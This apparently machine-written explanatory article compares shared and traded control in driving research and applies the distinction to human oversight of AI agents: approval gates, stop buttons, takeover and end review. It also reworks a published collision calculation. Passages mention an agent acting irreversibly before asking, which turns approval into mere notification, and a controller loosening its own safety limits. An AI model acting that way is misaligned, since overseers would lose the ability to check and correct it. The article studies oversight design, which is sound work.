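# Continuous Shared Control or Handoff: Two Models for Human Oversight of AI Agents

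## What it means to share control and to trade it

A person and a machine that can both do a job have two basic ways to divide it. They can work on it at the same time, which researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) call shared control, or they can take turns, which is called traded control or a handoff. The distinction comes from work on remote-controlled machines, and researchers have argued about it most in driving. It now also matters for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Whoever sets an agent to work has to decide when to check what it is doing, when it must stop and wait, and who does the work in between.

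Cars can share control with a driver or trade it. In a car with lane-keeping assistance, the driver keeps both hands on the wheel. If the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, a motor in the steering column adds a small torque towards the centre. The driver feels the tug and either gives way or pushes back, and the two forces together determine where the car goes. Other cars steer themselves along a motorway while the driver watches the road with idle hands. When such a car reaches roadworks that its software cannot handle, a chime sounds and the driver must steer. This driver has to resume a task that the lane-keeping driver never stopped doing.

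### The definitions

The usual starting point is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. It distinguishes shared control from traded control by time alone. A person and a computer share control if they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it if they work on the same task at different times.

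Later writers used these terms less carefully. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, complain that even human factors experts use "shared control" for almost any arrangement in which the machine is imperfect and the person matters. They cite the design researcher Donald Norman, who pointed out that many of these arrangements are really traded control, because the automation does the work and the person monitors it.

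Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, proposed a stricter definition. The person and the robot must act at the same time, inside one perception-action cycle (the loop of sensing a situation, acting on it and sensing the result), on a changing task that either of them could do alone under ideal circumstances. Each condition keeps something out:

- Acting at the same time excludes traded control, because the person leaves the loop and comes back later.
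- The perception-action cycle excludes warnings and decision aids. A lane-departure buzzer senses the road but does not steer. The driver still has to decide what to do and then do it.
- The requirement that either party could do the task alone excludes some systems that look very cooperative. Certain military aircraft are so unstable that they cannot fly without rapid corrections from a computer. Pilot and computer are both busy for the whole flight, but with different tasks.

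Abbink and colleagues collect several looser definitions of shared control. Under one that Sheridan gave later, in 1989, a person shares control by supervising some variables while directly controlling others. Under another, by Endsley and Kaber, control is shared when the person and computer both generate options, the person picks one, and both help carry it out. Some ways of working with AI meet these looser definitions but not the strict one.

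Traded control also takes several forms, which differ mainly in what triggers the exchange. A driver may switch the automation on with a button, or emergency braking may override the driver automatically. The labels "shared" and "traded" apply to individual tasks, not to whole vehicles. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver using both guiding torque on the steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, who shares control of the steering and trades control of the car-following.

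### Sharing through force and sharing through software

In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both push on the same control. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes a steering design by Griffiths and Gillespie that works like a spring. The controller uses the car's position in the lane to compute a target angle for the wheel, and a motor pulls the wheel towards it. The tyres still respond directly to the wheel's actual position. The driver can stay relaxed, actively give way or resist, and can always feel which way the controller is pulling.

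The stiffness of the spring determines how much authority the machine has. No spring means manual driving, and an extremely stiff spring amounts to full automation. In between, a stiffer spring gives more help when the controller is right but is harder to overpower when it is wrong. If the motor can never push harder than the driver, the driver can always override it.

In input-mixing shared control, the driver turns the wheel, the controller computes its own steering angle, and software blends the two into a single command, for instance as a weighted average. The driver can no longer reliably tell from the position of their hands where the tyres point. In their 2018 paper, Abbink and colleagues object that this gives the machine final authority over the steering and masks what the controller is doing unless designers add some feedback. They say that in good shared control, each party should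 perceive directly how the other is changing its intended action, without waiting to see what the vehicle does. They allow that input mixing may work well where the automation is always reliable and the driver is unlikely to steer responsibly.

Surgery has examples of both shared and traded control. Researchers have investigated heart operations in which the robotic instrument moves with the beating heart while the surgeon works on a still image. This is input mixing, because the surgeon and the controller act together but the surgeon gets no continuous signal of what the controller is doing. With the RIO system for orthopaedic surgery, the surgeon moves the cutting arm by hand and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned area, which is haptic sharing. The ROBODOC system mills the bone by itself. The surgeon chooses the implant and its placement beforehand, then monitors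 the milling and can abort it. Most oversight of AI agents is similar, in that a person sets the task, monitors the agent and can stop it.

### What an AI agent does in a run

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. Each system had to be public and interactive, work through several steps, and call tools or execute actions. The last two features make up the core of an agent and form a loop.

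Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, use the example of a software agent that has to add a feature to a large body of code, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the main copy. A run of that kind might go as follows:

1. The person types the request.
2. The language model produces a plan in words: find the relevant files, change them, run the tests.
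3. The model writes out a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. It might name a file to open.
4. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the call and adds the result (here, the contents of the file) to the text that the model works from.
5. The model produces the next call on the basis of that result. It may edit the file, then run the tests, then revise the edit because two tests failed.
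6. The run ends when the model produces a closing message in place of another call.

The language model only produces text. The harness executes its calls, changing files and sending emails, so developers can also use the harness to let a person step in before a call runs, between two calls, or after the last one.

### Oversight designs on the same scale

A person can take different positions in this loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring, intervening, inspecting the result and investigating an incident afterwards, and notes that each position gives the person different information and a different workload. The table places seven common designs, including two from writing and coding assistants, on the scale from shared to traded control.

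| Design | What the person does | What the machine does meanwhile | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions | Types, and accepts or ignores the text offered at the cursor | Offers new text as the person types | Decision aid, with a very short trade at each acceptance |
| Jointly edited document | Edits the work | Edits the same work | Shared, in an extended sense |
| Approval of each action | Says yes or no to the next step | Waits | Traded |
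| Approval of a plan | Reads the plan, perhaps corrects it, and accepts it | Waits, then carries out the plan | Traded, unless both rework the plan together |
| Watching with a stop button | Watches, and can halt the run | Acts | Traded |
| Takeover | Does the next part directly | Waits | Traded |
| Review at the end | Judges the finished work | Nothing; the run is over | Traded |

Inline suggestions, like the lane-departure buzzer, fall outside the strict definition of shared control, because the model's text has no effect until the person presses a key to accept it. They are the design most easily mistaken for shared control, since person and model are both active, the suggestion changes with every few keystrokes, and either could write the next line. They have a fair claim to count under Endsley and Kaber's looser definition, since person and machine both generate options and the person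 selects.

The jointly edited document comes closest to the strict definition. Both parties change the same text while it is in progress, and the result can differ from what either would have written alone. But each edit still belongs to one party, whereas the steering wheel merges both inputs into one movement. If the agent drafts the third part of a report while the person writes the first, they have only split the work.

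In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) describe two people who share control of a table as they carry it. A third person who calls out "turn around" is cooperating with them, though one might be tempted to call that shared control too if the carriers always obeyed. Flemisch and colleagues ask anyone who extends the term beyond physical contact to say so explicitly. Calling a jointly edited document "shared control" extends the term in this way, which seems reasonable because person and agent work on the same thing at the same time. Approving a step or typing an instruction to a running agent is more like calling out directions.

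An approval gate trades control to a person only long enough for them to say yes or no. The value of that control depends on where the gate is placed. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automations that people publish on the n8n platform, distinguishes workflows in which a model's output directly triggers an outside action, workflows that need approval first, and workflows in which the model only drafts. A person still decides whether to send an email that the model saves as a draft, but not one that the model sends itself, even if the wording is identical. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later tool call, and that if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

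Plan approval also shows that a person and an agent can trade control between levels of a task. Abbink and colleagues describe robots that work this way, where the person sets a goal and the robot does the lower-level work. If the person and agent instead rewrite the plan together before the agent runs it, they share control of planning and trade control of execution.

Engineers since the 1960s have called watching with a stop button "supervisory control". The person sets goals, the machine pursues them by itself for a while, and the person steps in when needed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) traces this shift from operator to supervisor back to Sheridan's work, and cautions that his framework was made for physical systems with a clear ground truth. It is much harder to see from outside whether an agent has understood a vague request than whether a car is in its lane.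 Stopping an agent is also less simple, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a designer has to decide whether an interrupted agent aborts at once or finishes its current step, and how to roll back what it has already done.

Taking over from an AI agent is like taking the wheel when a self-driving car chimes on the motorway, except that the person often starts the exchange. Feng and colleagues mention Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, which lets the user take direct control of the browser. The agent can also start the exchange. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points to older research on transfer of control, which weighs the quality of each party's decisions against delay and the burden of coordinating. The paper suggests that such rules could determine when an agent should act, ask for information, seek authorization or return control.

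Review at the end is a single exchange of control, and its value depends on what has already taken effect. A pull request changes nothing in the main copy of the code until someone merges it, so the reviewer can still reject the change. But if the agent has already sent messages or deleted files, the reviewer can only find out what happened.

The word "handoff" has a second, quite different use in AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses it for AI companies' gradual delegation of their own research and development to internal agents. A handoff in this sense is complete once no person remains in the loop, whereas in traded control the person expects to get control back.

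### Out of the loop

Trading control has a well-known drawback that researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone who only supervises a machine tends to lose track of the situation, and is then slow or wrong when it is time to act. De Winter and colleagues list this loss of awareness as one of six pitfalls of automation. They explain that the supervisor takes in less of the situation, and so may miss something important, fail to grasp what it means or not foresee what comes next. The supervisor may also lose track of which mode the machine is in. A developer who comes back after half an hour to an agent that has stopped with a question is in much the same position as the driver who hears the chime, but usually has longer to think.

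The loss is not inevitable. De Winter and colleagues also cite studies in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because automation leaves them more attention to spare. A lot depends on the time budget, which is the time between when a person could first notice a problem and when it can no longer be prevented. Abbink and colleagues, who favour sharing, accept that trading may be better when the time budget is long enough for the person to get back into the task and the system can signal accurately and in good time that it needs help. They doubt whether machines can meet the second condition, because a machine's limits change with the weather, the road and other conditions.

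## The argument among driving researchers over which is safer

Abbink and de Winter disagree on many points, including whether a car can alert its driver early enough when it needs help. Both work at Delft University of Technology, and they debated shared and traded control in front of their students for about ten years. The 2022 paper by de Winter and colleagues presents the debate in the same order as the lectures. De Winter lists six pitfalls of automation, Abbink argues that haptic shared control avoids them, and de Winter answers that traded control is safer. Petermeijer, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, then works out when each is right. The format encourages exaggeration, and Petermeijer accuses both colleagues of cherry-picking.

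### Six pitfalls and where they come from

All six pitfalls concern a person who mostly supervises a machine and occasionally takes over from it.

- The supervisor falls out of the loop and may mistake the machine's mode. A mode error contributed to the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill of 1967, when the tanker's master found a lever in the wrong position.
- People lose skills that they stop using (deskilling). In a 1958 experiment, people who came back to a tracking task after one or two years needed about 15 minutes to recover their old performance.
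- The workload is uneven, with too little to do until something breaks and then too much. A minor fault can set off dozens of alarms at once.
- People use up a safety gain by taking more risk, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. After ships got radar in the mid-twentieth century, they sailed faster through the seaways.
- People trust a machine more than it deserves (misuse). One review collected 158 errors by drivers using GPS devices, and 28% of them involved a death.
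- People switch off or ignore a machine that would have helped them (disuse). Some drivers leave lane-keeping assistance off because it annoys them.

The evidence behind the list is uneven. Showing that automation erodes skill would require keeping one group on the automation and another off it for a long time, which is hard to arrange. De Winter therefore relies on comparisons such as one in which short-haul airline pilots, who land more often, flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, but the two groups flew different aircraft. Whether today's cars have the workload problem is also unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies find partial automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving.

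Much of the list goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about control rooms in the process industries. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result opposite to what one might expect. One irony is that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators with the tasks the designers could not automate.

Taking over in an emergency is one of the jobs automation leaves to people. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have lost them. Yet human control is most needed when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also points out that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, while an operator reacting to an alarm doesn't get that time.

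The other job is monitoring, and even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also knew of a case of disuse, a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was there.

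Her remedies favour different sides of the later debate. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, which supports Abbink's side. But for failures that develop within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, because even an operator fully engaged with the process would have had no warning. If engineers cannot provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the plant.

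### Abbink's case for sharing

Abbink accepts the list of pitfalls but blames them on the decision to trade control, since the same software can also be used to share it. Adaptive cruise control calculates how fast the car should go and sets that speed itself. Abbink's laboratory fed the same calculation into a gas pedal that pushes against the driver's foot, so the driver still controlled the following distance and could feel what the software recommended.

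Abbink expects this constant feedback to help with almost every pitfall. Drivers with their hands on the wheel have a steady workload and keep practising. They also feel when the guidance pulls the wrong way, so they learn where the software is unreliable, which should keep them from trusting it too much or too little. Abbink concedes that behavioural adaptation remains a problem, but he thinks designers can anticipate it.

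Corrections also work differently. In the traded systems he describes, a small push on the wheel switches the automation off, so a driver who only wanted a little more distance from a lorry is left steering alone. With haptic sharing, the driver pushes the wheel, the car moves over and the guidance stays on. The software can also learn from the correction and adjust its path. Some manufacturers have adopted part of this idea. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) note in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that, at the time of their study, Ford's and Nissan's lane centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla's and General Motors' did not. *The Haptic Link Enabling Driver-Automation Teaming* (2024) proposes steering control that would also let a driver intervene without fully deactivating the automation.

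Airline pilots have traded control with autopilots for decades, but Abbink expects the pitfalls of doing so to be worse on the road. He notes that airlines select their pilots, train them extensively and put them in pairs, with checklists and air traffic control to support them. Drivers, he argues, are amateurs who meet the limits of the software more often and usually have much less time to respond.

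Abbink recommends sharing only while drivers remain responsible and must be able to step in at any moment. Once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to accept responsibility while it is active, he thinks traded control is best. Part of his argument is about fairness, because drivers become scapegoats if the law blames them for failures that the design made hard to catch. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), which Abbink co-wrote, starts from the same worry, but its findings only partly support sharing. Drivers' comments suggested that they felt less in control when the automation resisted them, and that subtle guidance helped when it matched what they wanted to do.

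The case for shared control is weakest on long-term effects. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that experiments had shown short-term gains from haptic guidance, but that there was little experimental evidence on overreliance or skill retention. Petermeijer raises a similar doubt in the debate, suggesting that after months with such a system, drivers might keep their hands on the wheel but stop paying attention.

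### De Winter's case for trading

De Winter starts from Sheridan, who asked in 1995 whether "human-centred automation" was a contradiction in terms. People can be slow and unreliable, which is why operators of high-speed trains and nuclear plants have to keep their hands off in some critical situations. A system that keeps the driver in the loop is still subject to the driver's errors. De Winter also thinks Abbink underrates the machines. By 2022 Waymo was deploying cars without a steering wheel, and Mercedes-Benz had announced a system that would let drivers read the news under certain conditions.

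He regards the measured gains from sharing as small and in a task that automation already does better than people. Haptic guidance helps drivers stay slightly closer to the centre of the lane, but if accurate lane-keeping were the goal, there would be no reason to involve a person. This objection misses part of Abbink's argument. Abbink had written in earlier papers that he wants sharing to keep drivers able to catch errors, and does not expect it to improve their driving much.

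De Winter's argument is stronger when he says that shared control has some of the pitfalls it was meant to avoid. Drivers in one simulator study drove faster with steering guidance than without it. Skills may still fade, since research on motor learning has found that physically guiding a movement does not help people learn it and may hinder them. The guidance forces are sometimes too weak to feel, so drivers cannot always tell whether the system is on, and manufacturers have to add status lights and warnings. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) later made a more general version of this complaint, applying Bainbridge's idea of irony to the human factors field's own reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

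Shared control can create conflicts between the driver and the software. If the software plans to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane, they push the wheel in opposite directions. A driver who finds this annoying may turn the system off and lose all its benefits. The software could try to infer what the driver intends, but it will sometimes be wrong. De Winter considers lane changes under haptic shared control "rather contentious" for this reason.

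A later paper, *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025), argues that sharing is particularly valuable in lane changes, because tight limits on space and time make them demanding for drivers. It also describes blending as the dominant approach in shared control. Blending in software keeps the driver and the machine from working against each other at the wheel, but it removes the feedback that Abbink values. The paper also uses "shared control" to include switching between driver and machine, which de Winter would call trading.

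Automatic emergency braking is de Winter's main example of a machine that does better without the driver. Abbink wants to leave it out of the comparison because it acts at the last possible moment, for example less than 0.8 seconds before a collision, when a driver could not respond in time, and because nobody keeps accelerating in the belief that the system will brake for them. De Winter calls this a "no true Scotsman" argument, which protects a claim from counterexamples by redefining it.

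Abbink has the stronger argument under the strict definition of shared control, because the driver could not do this braking alone. But de Winter is right that the boundary moves as machines take over more of the driving. Neither point settles who should steer between emergencies. De Winter and colleagues note in their conclusion that a car could combine haptic lane-keeping with automatic evasive steering if designers work out how the two should interact.

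### Petermeijer's rule

Petermeijer thinks de Winter and Abbink disagree mostly because they have different roads in mind. De Winter assumes automation can cope with most environments, or soon will, while Abbink assumes it will struggle for a long time with even moderately complex ones. Both would like cars to be fully autonomous eventually, but they disagree about what to do while automation is imperfect.

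The complexity of the environment matters because it affects the time budget. On a simple road, the software can perceive and predict what is coming, so it can ask for help early. The driver then has time to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, and mistakes are uncommon. In a more complex environment, the software may recognise its limits only at the last moment, or not at all. Drivers who take over on short notice often make mistakes, so it is safer if they were steering all along. Petermeijer's recommendations follow from this:

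| Environment | Time budget | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and well structured, with a car that can bring itself to safety | Long and known in advance | Traded |
| Moderately complex, with poorly defined system limits | Short or unknown | Shared |
| Very complex, such as a city centre with mixed traffic | Too short for the automation to be of use | Manual |

Existing systems fit the top row fairly well. The Mercedes-Benz system worked only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h, so that it could give ten seconds' notice. Emergency braking also counts as simple, since it is relatively easy to tell that a crash is about to happen and that braking hard is the best response.

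Petermeijer draws three curves of performance against complexity. Traded control performs best when complexity is low and gets worse as it rises. The curve for manual control is an upside-down U, because drivers get drowsy on easy roads and overloaded on difficult ones. Shared control outperforms manual control over a wide range of complexity and overtakes traded control in the middle. At the highest complexity, even shared control has to be switched off.

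The curves are hypothetical. Petermeijer bases their general shape on earlier findings and says their exact form depends on what the automation can do. As the automation improves, he expects the curve for traded control to extend to the right and the need for shared control to shrink. The graph also has no unit for complexity, so a designer cannot use it to decide where on a given road to switch from one kind of control to another.

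The rule is harder to apply on a real journey. Petermeijer admits that in urban driving nobody knows the time budget in advance. For cities he recommends either shared control or traded control with the driver's hands always near the wheel, which gives up much of the freedom that makes trading attractive. A car that moves between rows of the table also has to hand over control each time, and he calls the change to manual control costly. A driver going from motorway to suburb to city centre might go through two such changes and could lose track of the mode at each.

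### How reliable the automation has to be

De Winter tries to settle the question with a calculation based on a simulator study in which automatic steering either avoided a pedestrian or, to imitate a fault, steered into oncoming traffic. With traded control, the steering wheel was disconnected, so the driver could not interfere. If the automation steers wrongly in 1% of emergencies, de Winter expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with traded control, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

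It is worth taking the calculation apart. Let *r* be the share of emergencies in which the automation is right. Let *a* be the chance that a driver who shares control crashes when the automation is right, and *b* the chance that the driver crashes when it is wrong. The automation alone crashes in 1 − *r* of cases. Driver and automation together crash in *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* of cases. Sharing is therefore safer only if

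(1 − *r*)(1 − *b*) > *ra*

The driver must prevent more crashes by overruling the machine when it is wrong than they cause by interfering when it is right.

De Winter's 55 collisions imply that *a* is about 5% for strong guidance. Even if the driver corrected every one of the machine's errors, sharing would cause fewer crashes than the automation alone only if the machine were right less than about 95% of the time. De Winter claims that the automation alone would still cause fewer crashes if it were right only 75% of the time. For strong guidance, that holds only if drivers failed to avert a crash in at least 86% of the faulty cases, so his result depends heavily on how hard strong guidance is to overpower. For weak guidance, the same calculation gives an *a* above 20%.

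The 99% is an assumption, and the calculation covers only real emergencies. It leaves out cases where the machine swerves when nothing is wrong, which matter because ordinary driving has far more uneventful moments than emergencies. It also covers only a single, sudden manoeuvre, where Bainbridge would have expected the human to be least useful. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports that sharing control improved safety in evasive steering and in overtaking with poor visibility. But the study tested eight drivers and compared shared control with driving without that support, so its results do not answer de Winter.

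In Abbink's preferred example, the automation instead stops working without warning just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stay on the road, while drivers who had handed it over do not. De Winter objects that such a badly timed total failure is rare. The example is also an easier test of shared control than a controller that actively steers the wrong way, because the driver has nothing to push against.

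De Winter also expects investigators and engineers to remove faults as they appear, as they do in aviation. Better automation fails less often, but each remaining failure may be worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. DOA is the degree of automation, roughly how much of a task the machine does. A higher degree should improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but worsen performance when it fails, because the person has lost awareness of the situation. Wickens and other researchers had found this pattern in an earlier analysis of 18 studies. Bainbridge made a similar point when she wrote that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

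Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the effect because almost none of those 18 studies observed professionals in realistic settings. In their own study of nuclear power plant crews, they found no such loss with more automation. Wickens and colleagues reply that the study could not show what happens when the automation helping the crew fails, because a valve in the plant stuck while the crew's computerised procedures kept working. They also point to the small number of crews and to the operators' own ratings, which did fit the lumberjack pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning were not persuaded (*The Harder They Fall?*, 2020). Wickens and colleagues themselves call the evidence from complex settings ambiguous, so Petermeijer can reasonably cite the effect as a warning, but it is a weak basis for prediction.

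If the effect is real, there might be a way to soften it without automating less. Slides hosted by NASA propose transparency, meaning that the automation should show enough of its workings to keep people aware of the situation, but they leave open whether this would be a "free lunch". Haptic feedback could be seen as one kind of transparency, but any such signal has to be reliable. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025), a study of simulated air traffic control, combined higher-degree automation with a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft. The results suggest that the combination is useful when the higher-degree automation fails and the highlighting still works. When both failed, people detected failures less well, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. A driver who relies on the feel of the wheel could be misled in the same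 way if the guidance and the feedback come from the same faulty sensor.

Shared control also depends on software to limit the machine's authority, and that software can go wrong. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) describes a weakness in systems that adjust the machine's authority while it is helping to steer. If they calculate the limits from the vehicle's actual path, unsafe assistance changes that path and shifts the limits with it, so a bad controller could loosen its own limits.

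## Simulator and test-track experiments on shared and traded driving

Few of the experiments cited by either side of the debate compare shared control with traded control. De Winter and colleagues mention a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car and another of 189 studies on the design of take-over warnings. They name only two articles that compare the two kinds of control directly, a 2010 field test of military equipment and a 2021 simulator study. Much of the other evidence compares shared control with manual driving. Such comparisons can show that guidance helps a driver, but not that it works better than a handoff.

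### Steering on an ordinary road

On ordinary roads, haptic guidance makes steering slightly more accurate. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman, de Winter and Abbink, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane when they steered alone and 7.4 cm with guidance. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter found a larger gain on a wider road in 2015, from 23 cm to 14 or 16 cm depending on the type of guidance.

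The drivers in Melman's study also went faster with guidance, averaging 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7 km/h without it. A car at the higher speed has about 15% more kinetic energy, which matters more in a crash than being 1.3 cm closer to the centre of the lane. The drivers did not speed up when the guidance faded out above a set speed. Drivers using adaptive cruise control, a form of traded control, also went faster in a 1998 simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis.

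Abbink relies more on his 2012 study with Mulder and Boer. On a road with mild curves, drivers who shared the steering strayed less from the centre than drivers who steered alone. They also did better than the guidance alone, tested with drivers' hands off the wheel. Abbink concludes that driver and automation together outperform either one. But the guiding forces were too small to hold the lane well without a driver, whereas a traded system would use a controller built to steer alone. De Winter cites vehicle tests from 1998 in which such a controller, following magnetic markers buried in the road, kept its lane more accurately than a human driver.

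The results for car-following are less clear. In a 2008 study by de Winter, drivers kept a slightly less steady gap with a force-feedback gas pedal than without one (a standard deviation of 0.49 to 0.55 seconds with the pedal and 0.48 without). The debate paper also cites a pedal study by Mulder as evidence of an improvement, but the figures it gives for that study favour manual driving, so either the claim or the figures are probably wrong.

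Drivers of production cars seem to prefer traded systems. In a 2017 study, drivers who had used four such cars on real roads gave lane-keeping assistance relatively low trust ratings, partly because it was uncomfortable, and rated adaptive cruise control higher. However, the difference in ratings may not be due to shared versus traded control, because one system steers and the other controls speed.

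### When the automation misses something

Abbink's example of automation that fails just before a curve comes from an experiment published in 2008 by Flemisch and several co-authors. A simulated sensor fault switched off the automation without warning. Every driver who had handed over the steering left the road, while the drivers who shared it stayed in their lane. The drivers who had handed over the steering had almost no time to take it back.

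In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) gave drivers more time. Eleven people steered a simulated military vehicle at a constant 36 km/h along a track with ten obstacles in the middle. Each obstacle came into view 40 metres ahead, leaving about four seconds to avoid it. In every run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and another two from the automation, and the drivers knew this.

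Each driver made three runs with haptic shared control, three with an autopilot that they could switch off by pressing a button on the wheel, and three in which they steered until the automation calculated that a collision was coming and took over the steering. The paper calls all three methods "control sharing", but the button and the automatic intervention are both ways of trading control. The table gives the number of obstacles hit.

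| Arrangement | Visible to both | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |
| Autopilot with a takeover button | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Automation takes the wheel when needed | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic sharing gave the best overall performance. Their evidence supports this well in the comparison with automatic intervention. When the automation swerved for an obstacle the drivers could not see, many of them would not let go of the wheel and hit or narrowly missed it.

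The evidence against the autopilot is much weaker. The difference of four collisions is not statistically significant, and it comes from obstacles that both driver and automation could see. Haptic sharing did better on two measures of the path around the obstacles that drivers avoided. The cars swung out slightly less and began to move aside 0.86 metres earlier, which is less than a tenth of a second at that speed.

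The fault in the last column is closest to Flemisch's experiment, because the automation failed silently and only the driver could prevent a crash. The autopilot drivers hit one obstacle and the sharing drivers hit two. Drivers who had handed over the steering did about as well as those who had kept it when they had four seconds to react and knew that the automation would miss some obstacles.

This is a fairer test of the two models than most, because both arrangements used the same planning software and the motor pushed equally hard in each. Petermeijer calls for this kind of experimental control in his part of the debate. One result counts against both models. When the driver or the automation drove alone, each hit none of the obstacles it could detect, but together they hit nine of the 594 that both could detect.

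### Emergency steering with one second to act

De Winter based his calculation on a second experiment at the University of Michigan, which gave drivers about one second. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) put 48 drivers aged 20 to 30 into a simulator at a constant 60 km/h. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles entered the lane from the right and stopped in the middle. The automation then steered left around them and asked the driver to take over again.

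The drivers formed three groups of 16. One group had traded control, with a steering wheel that moved but had no effect while the automation was steering. The other two shared control through a motor that gave strong guidance in one group and weak guidance in the other. The strong guidance was about three times as stiff. Each driver met eight obstacles that the automation handled correctly, and it first failed in the last trial. For half the drivers, an obstacle appeared and the automation did nothing ("idle" automation). For the others, it steered into oncoming traffic although there was no obstacle ("adversarial" automation). The researchers had told all the drivers that the automation would always turn on and help.

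| Collisions | Automation correct | Automation idle | Automation adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded control | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Strong guidance | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Weak guidance | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The test design determined two of the figures for traded control. The 0 of 128 was inevitable because the automation's path always avoided the obstacle and the driver could not interfere, and the 8 of 8 because the car ignored the driver's attempts to steer back.

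The figures for shared control do measure drivers. People startled by a sudden swerve tend to steer against it, and they can overpower weak guidance. The drivers with strong guidance said they noticed the adversarial fault but found it hard to overpower the motor in time. With weak guidance, drivers crashed about as often when the automation worked (23%) as when it did nothing (25%). The second figure comes from only eight drivers, but the weak guidance may not have helped at all, and there was no group without automation for comparison.

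### Reworking the calculation for 1,000 emergencies

De Winter's totals for 99% reliability follow from these collision rates if the remaining 1% of cases are adversarial:

- Traded control: 990 × 0/128 + 10 × 8/8 = 10 collisions
- Strong guidance: 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 ≈ 46 + 9 = 55 collisions
- Weak guidance: 990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 ≈ 224 + 4 = 228 collisions

Nearly all the collisions with shared control come from the 990 cases in which the machine was right and the driver interfered. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability and for idle automation, which de Winter leaves out. Each cell gives the expected collisions per 1,000 cases with traded control, strong guidance and weak guidance, in that order.

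| Automation is right in | If it is adversarial otherwise | If it is idle otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of cases | 10 / 55 / 228 | 8 / 51 / 227 |
| 90% | 100 / 130 / 241 | 75 / 92 / 229 |
| 75% | 250 / 254 / 264 | 188 / 160 / 232 |
| 60% | 400 / 378 / 286 | 300 / 228 / 236 |

Traded control is clearly best when the automation is 99% reliable, whichever fault occurs, and it is still best at 90%. De Winter also claims that it causes fewer crashes even at 75%, which is barely true for adversarial faults. Below about 73%, weak guidance does best. Strong guidance is never best for this kind of fault, because a driver can hardly stop it from swerving into traffic. If the automation fails by doing nothing, strong guidance does better than traded control once reliability falls below about 84%, so de Winter's claim is false for these faults. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no statistically significant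 difference between the groups for idle automation, so that part of the table is only a rough indication.

The adversarial column is not much more certain, because each rate for a fault comes from eight drivers who each encountered the fault once. If one more driver with strong guidance had avoided the oncoming traffic, strong guidance would cause about 223 collisions at 75% reliability, clearly fewer than with traded control.

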